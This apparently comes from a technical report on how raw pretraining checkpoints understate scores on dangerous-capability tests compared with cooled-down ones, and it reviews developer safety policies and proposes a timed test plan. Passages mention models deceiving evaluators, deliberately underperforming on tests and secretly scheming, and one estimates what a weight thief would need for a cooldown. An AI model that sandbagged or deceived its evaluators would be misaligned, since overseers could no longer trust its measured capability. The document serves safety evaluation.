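Varying the schedule is the most thorough check, but it usually takes the most compute. If an ability's onset stays at the same token count when the peak learning rate or the length of the decline changes, the schedule isn't causing it. If the onset moves with the decline, the schedule probably is the cause. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* compared more than 100 runs with different peak rates, batch sizes, model sizes and schedule shapes. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* tried 16 variations of the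 schedule on image models and added 12 runs whose settings were hidden from whoever did the analysis. Few groups could repeat a run of several trillion tokens, so for the large public suites the practical choice is between averaging checkpoints and cooling down a few branches.

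## Dangerous-capability tests during training

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could cause severe harm, or help someone cause it, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Developers run the most thorough tests on finished models, but many also test during training because safeguards take time to prepare and some risks begin before release. If these earlier tests use raw checkpoints, the cooldown gap could make the model look safer than it is.

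### Why developers test before training ends

How early developers need to test a model depends on the risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report on how leading developers test their models, misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so developers can address it close to release. Other risks can arise before release. A well-equipped attacker could steal the weights during training. A model that can act on its own might do something unexpected even in a controlled setting, and one that can deceive people might undermine the tests.

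Early results also help developers plan. A developer that expects to need stronger safeguards can start building them, and one that finds a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready can pause the run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers. Eight include conditions for halting development, nine cover the timing or frequency of tests, and seven cover elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of.

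### What the rules require

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree, in the provisions METR quotes, to run light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. These points can be set by time or training compute, for example. Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the market. They may continue developing it only if the risks are acceptable, and they must act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

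California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new model. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

The companies also have their own policies. The main ones here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the European and Californian requirements, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

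| Rules | When to test | How to avoid underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Light tests at trigger points, and a full assessment at least before release | State-of-the-art elicitation in full evaluations |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A risk report every three to six months, mainly on deployed models, with extra analyses of much riskier ones | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no set method |
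| OpenAI, version 2 | Before major deployments, and at a chosen checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk | The strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses; the result counts as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Before the first outside release, with checks for large changes after later post-training runs | Suitable tools and extra computing time, plus alert thresholds that give advance warning |

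The Code's elicitation standard covers full evaluations but not the light tests at trigger points. This gap matters for raw checkpoints because the light tests are the ones a developer is most likely to run in the middle of pretraining. For full evaluations, the Code gives fine-tuning, prompting and tools as examples of elicitation, and an evaluator could reasonably add a cooldown.

Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's rules for risk assessment and the Frontier Model Forum's chapter on timing do not mention the learning rate or cooldowns. The Forum comes closest when it says that testing an early-stage model on a benchmark may not be informative before fine-tuning. It adds that testing models during training raises technical problems that need more research.

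Anthropic's previous policy, version 2.2, relied more directly on mid-run readings. Under that version, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could immediately provide, Anthropic would monitor its next models during pretraining and pause if one became as capable as the first. Anthropic would have been comparing a partly trained model with a finished one. If a short cooldown would raise the new model's score by 3 points, the new model could score 2 points below the old one before the cooldown and still be more capable after it. The current version has no such rule and sets no schedule for tests during training.

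G42, a technology company, uses a similar comparison in the policy that METR quotes. If another organisation's model is definitely below a danger threshold and a G42 model scores lower on relevant benchmarks, G42 presumes its model is below the threshold too. A raw checkpoint could pass that screen too easily.

### The late-warning argument

The case for worrying about raw checkpoints has three premises and a conclusion:

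1. Developers decide whether to add safeguards or stop training on the basis of measured capability.
2. A raw checkpoint scores lower than the same checkpoint after a cooldown.
3. Anyone who holds the weights can cool them with little further training.
4. Tests on raw checkpoints therefore warn later than they should.

Developers consider measured capability in these decisions but rarely act on a score alone. OpenAI can choose a checkpoint for testing because of a forecast. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Forecasts can also do more than extrapolate raw scores. For instance, Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method predicts abilities that a model doesn't yet show.

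A developer may also act before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under such a standard, low raw scores are most harmful when a developer uses them to rule a capability out.

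There is good evidence that raw checkpoints do worse than cooled-down ones on loss, but less evidence that they do worse on dangerous-capability tests. On ordinary benchmarks, the measured gap is usually a few points or less when the training data stay the same. The gap may be larger on tests of hacking or laboratory skills, because many of them involve long tasks in which one mistake means failure. A small improvement at each step could then raise the score a lot, as with long solutions in mathematics, but this is a conjecture.

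The direction of the gap is uncertain after fine-tuning, because the results of Yano and colleagues conflict with those of Qi and colleagues. Good elicitation often includes fine-tuning, so the premise may fail for the tests that developers trust most.

The developer can easily cool a checkpoint because it already has the machines, the data and the optimizer state. A thief would need a training setup and suitable text, but not an enormous budget. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a cooldown like the ones for LLM-jp-4 (8.6 billion weights, 0.21 trillion tokens) needs about 1.1 × 10²² operations. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 7,500 chip-hours, or three days on 100 chips. With a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, the same cooldown would take those 100 chips about five weeks. A thief with several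 checkpoints could average them instead, and a thief with only one might get part of the benefit from ordinary fine-tuning at a falling learning rate.

Whether the warning comes late also depends on the risk in question. If the concern is what the model might do during training, the raw checkpoint is the right one to test, because it is the model that is running. The cooled score is more relevant to theft and to planning safeguards for the finished model. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind considers further development acceptable only if the weights are adequately secured. A late reading could leave those weights under weaker protection for weeks.

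### How a gap adds to the weakness of the tests

Even perfect tests would warn late if they used raw checkpoints, and real tests are far from perfect. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the result of a set of tests as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. They place danger on a single scale $y$. If a system's true level is $y_t$ and the highest level that the tests detect is $\hat y$, then

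$$P(\hat y \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$. Weak tests cause two failures in this model: estimates that are too low, and delays in noticing that a system has crossed a threshold.

The cooldown gap fits in easily. Suppose the sensitivity has a constant value $k$ and the tests use a raw checkpoint whose level is $g$ below that of the cooled one. The chance of detecting that the cooled model is past a threshold $y^*$ is then

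$$1 - e^{-k\,(y_t - g - y^*)}$$

if $y_t$ is more than $g$ above the threshold, and zero otherwise. Take $k = 0.2$ per point, which means that the tests fall short of the true level by 5 points on average. When the cooled model is 5 points past the threshold, tests on it have a 63% chance of detecting this. With a gap of 3 points, tests on the raw checkpoint have a 33% chance.

The gap also delays detection. For a 90% chance of detection, the cooled model has to be 11.5 points past the threshold if the developer tests the cooled version and 14.5 points past it if the developer tests the raw one. In this example, weak tests delay detection more than the learning rate does. Better tests would reduce the 11.5 points but not the 3-point difference between the two versions.

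### Objections

Developers often reserve their decisive tests for after post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and begins once the pretraining cooldown is over. Google DeepMind conducts its critical capability assessment before the first outside release, and Anthropic ties its reports mainly to deployed models. One could argue that a misleading score from the middle of pretraining therefore does no harm, because a better test follows before anyone outside can use the model.

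Developers also use early measurements to decide how much testing to do later. The Frontier Model Forum describes "leading indicators", measurements during training that take few resources and show which models need closer study. If they suggest only a small improvement, the developer may use a streamlined assessment. Under the policy METR quotes, Microsoft runs such an assessment both during and after pretraining. Amazon also tests during training.

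The Frontier Model Forum suggests perplexity as one indicator, and the learning rate affects it directly. The loss gaps that Yano and colleagues measured, about 0.05 to 0.11, correspond to 5 to 12% higher perplexity. Developers look for departures from the pattern of earlier models, so a change of learning-rate schedule could mislead them. If the previous model used a cosine schedule and the new one uses WSD, the new model will look weak for most of its run and then improve abruptly during the cooldown.

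Both the low scores during training and the jump at the end could be misread. The Frontier Model Forum treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible sign of a faulty test or of a model that is deliberately underperforming. A team could therefore spend days investigating a model for deception when the score was low only because the learning rate was still high. The team could also mistake the jump at the end for a sudden new capability, with little time left to respond.

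Another objection is that better prompts, tools and reinforcement learning may change a score much more than a cooldown does. For that reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. A developer with little time for each checkpoint may well learn more from giving the model working tools than from running a cooldown.

This is a good argument about priorities, but the cooldown gap still matters because the effects can add up, and a developer can estimate the gap more easily than it can predict which tools someone will invent next year. How much the gap matters depends on how much of it remains after good elicitation, which a developer could measure by testing a raw and a cooled version of one checkpoint with identical tools and fine-tuning.

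Safety margins may also cover a gap of a few points, but they have to cover other errors too, and an error whose direction is known is better corrected. Anthropic once specified a sixfold buffer between a model and a capability threshold, then dropped the figure in 2024 because the science was not mature enough to determine the right size.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a buffer could run out. If scores rise by $d$ points with every doubling of training tokens, a gap of $g$ points is worth a factor of

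$$2^{\,g/d}$$

in training. The common-sense and science scores of Qi and colleagues rose by about 3 points per doubling. At that rate, the 2 to 4 points by which averaged checkpoints beat raw ones in the Nemotron run would be worth a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. Suppose a developer keeps a sixfold buffer and tests after every fourfold increase in training. It then has a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 to spare, slightly less than the smallest of these gaps would use up. The two figures come from very different models, so this only shows that a few points aren't always negligible.

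### Reinforcement learning

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning has a gap of its own. The weights may fluctuate as they do in pretraining, because each update depends on a small, noisy sample, in this case the model's own attempts at a task. If so, lowering the learning rate or averaging several checkpoints may reduce the fluctuation.

Reinforcement learning typically uses far lower learning rates than pretraining. In the valley picture, a rate 100 times lower would shrink the hill part to a hundredth of its size if the noise and the steepness of the surface stayed the same, but both change. Rewards of one or zero for a whole task can be much noisier than the loss on each token, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that the gap is small.

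A developer could check with fairly little compute whether averaging checkpoints or lowering the learning rate raises a model's scores on dangerous-capability tests during reinforcement learning. It could average several neighbouring checkpoints from late in the run, briefly train a copy of the newest one on the same tasks while lowering the learning rate, and compare both with the newest checkpoint. A control copy trained for the same time at the full learning rate would show how much of any gain came from the extra training.

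Most of the difference between an early checkpoint and the finished model probably exists because the early model is still learning, and no cooldown would remove that shortfall. The effect of the pretraining schedule may also change during post-training. Lu and colleagues found that models with nearly the same scores after supervised fine-tuning could have very different scores after reinforcement learning, so a gap that a team measures before reinforcement learning may not predict the gap after it.

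### Tests on successive checkpoints

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results on two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026. A higher score at a later checkpoint could come from more pretraining, a lower learning rate, new data, more reinforcement learning or better elicitation, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

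To explain a difference between two checkpoints' test results, an outside reader would need to know how many tokens each had trained on, its learning rate as a share of the peak, and what post-training it had received, as well as whether the prompts, tools and computing time were the same. If both checkpoints came after the pretraining cooldown, a missing learning-rate decay couldn't explain the difference, and reinforcement learning would be a more likely cause.

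The case for sharing such results before release doesn't depend on the learning rate. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking the smaller skills that a dangerous capability requires, and having developers tell government institutes as soon as they identify one. This would give warning well before a model reached a red line. A cooldown gap could delay finding each skill, but there would still be time to act if the tracked skills came far enough before the red line.

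Another proposal would have independent assessors examine the training run as well as the finished model. It is aimed at scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Signs of this might be visible partway through post-training and hidden by the end. The proposal includes three kinds of access:

- The assessors could test intermediate checkpoints, either directly or by giving the developer a fixed set of tests to run.
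- They could inspect fine-tuning data, training environments and records of the model's attempts.
- They could review the developer's decisions, such as the data it added after noticing bad behaviour.

Such assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. They would focus on what a model tends to do, and the difference in its benchmark scores before and after a cooldown reveals little about that. A raw checkpoint might even be better evidence of how a behaviour developed, because a cooldown trains the model further.

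Assessors who can only send questions to a checkpoint can't average its weights or run a learning-rate cooldown on it. They would have to ask the developer to do so, or at least to state the learning rate. If the developer supplied both raw and cooled versions of a few checkpoints, the assessors could estimate the gap in scores on their own tests and use it to adjust the remaining checkpoints' scores.

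### A test plan with numbers

A developer can run most of its tests without extra training and do the extra training for only a few. Suppose a model will train on 10 trillion tokens over 100 days, and the developer has an automated test of some dangerous skill, scored out of 100. The developer wants safeguards in place before the model could score 60 after a cooldown and fine-tuning. The scores in this example are invented and rise by a steady 2 points per trillion tokens.

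| Tokens | Raw score | Averaged score | Score after cooldown and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 41 | 44 | 48 |
| 6 trillion | 47 | 50 | 54 |
| 7.5 trillion | 50 | 53 | 57 |
| 9 trillion | 53 | 56 | 60 |
| 10 trillion | 55 | 58 | 62 |

The finished model passes the threshold, but neither the raw nor the averaged score ever reaches 60. A developer that waited for either score to reach 60 would get no warning before the final cooldown.

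The plan has five steps:

1. Run a short version of the test on the raw weights every six hours, to catch sudden changes.
2. Save a checkpoint each day and run the full test on the average of the last four.
3. Cool and fine-tune one early branch, ending at about 3 trillion tokens, to learn how far the averaged score falls short. In this example, the answer is 4 points.
4. Start another branch when the averaged score comes within a set margin of the threshold.
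5. Pause the trunk if the safeguards are not ready by the time the projected cooled score, allowing for noise, could be at the threshold.

The margin $M$ has to cover the remaining shortfall, the progress that the trunk makes while people respond, and noise:

$$M = g_A + s\,(L + \Delta) + 2\sigma$$

Here $g_A$ is the 4-point shortfall of the averaged score, and $s$ is the rise of 2 points per trillion tokens. $L$ is the training that takes place during the response. With 2 days for the branch, 5 for testing and 14 for preparing safeguards, it comes to 21 days, or 2.1 trillion tokens. $\Delta$ is the 0.1 trillion tokens between averaged readings. If the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.8 points, the margin is

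$$4 + 2\,(2.1 + 0.1) + 1.6 = 10 \text{ points}$$

The averaged score reaches 50 at 6 trillion tokens, on day 60. The safeguards are ready on day 81, when a cooled and fine-tuned model would score about 58. Its score would reach 60 on day 90, so the developer has nine days to spare. If the safeguards were late, the last step would pause the run on day 82, at a projected score of 58.4.

With the same 10-point margin on the raw score, the branch would start on day 75 and the safeguards would be ready on day 96, six days too late. Widening the raw margin to 13 points would fix this exactly as long as the raw score stays 3 points below the average, but that gap may change. If it grew to 5 points, the 13-point margin would start the branch on day 70, and the safeguards would be ready a day late. Averaging removes most of the gap, so the plan depends less on guessing its size.

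The response time affects the margin as much as the learning rate does. The branch takes two days if it runs on as many machines as the trunk. With a quarter as many, it would take eight days, and the margin would have to grow by 1.2 points. The Frontier Model Forum reports that testing whether a model has the key skills for a specific threat can take a few days to a couple of weeks. Allowing 14 days for tests instead of 5 would add another 1.8 points.

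In each branch, the developer should fine-tune both the cooled checkpoint and the raw checkpoint it started from, remove refusals as far as possible and give both the same tools. Taking the higher of the two scores slightly overstates capability when the scores are noisy, which is acceptable for a safety test. A third branch at about 8 trillion tokens would check the forecast. Three cooldowns of 0.2 trillion tokens each and six fine-tuning runs of 6.3 billion tokens each would use 0.64 trillion tokens in total, or about 6% of the planned run.

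The plan would fail if the skill appeared suddenly. The Index model gained about 35 points per trillion tokens on MMLU for a while, and at that rate the 10-point margin would disappear in three days. The raw checkpoints are therefore tested every six hours. Their scores are biased, but they can still reveal a sudden rise if the bias is constant. A rise of more than a point or two in a day should trigger a branch immediately and, if the skill is serious enough, a pause in the trunk until the result arrives.
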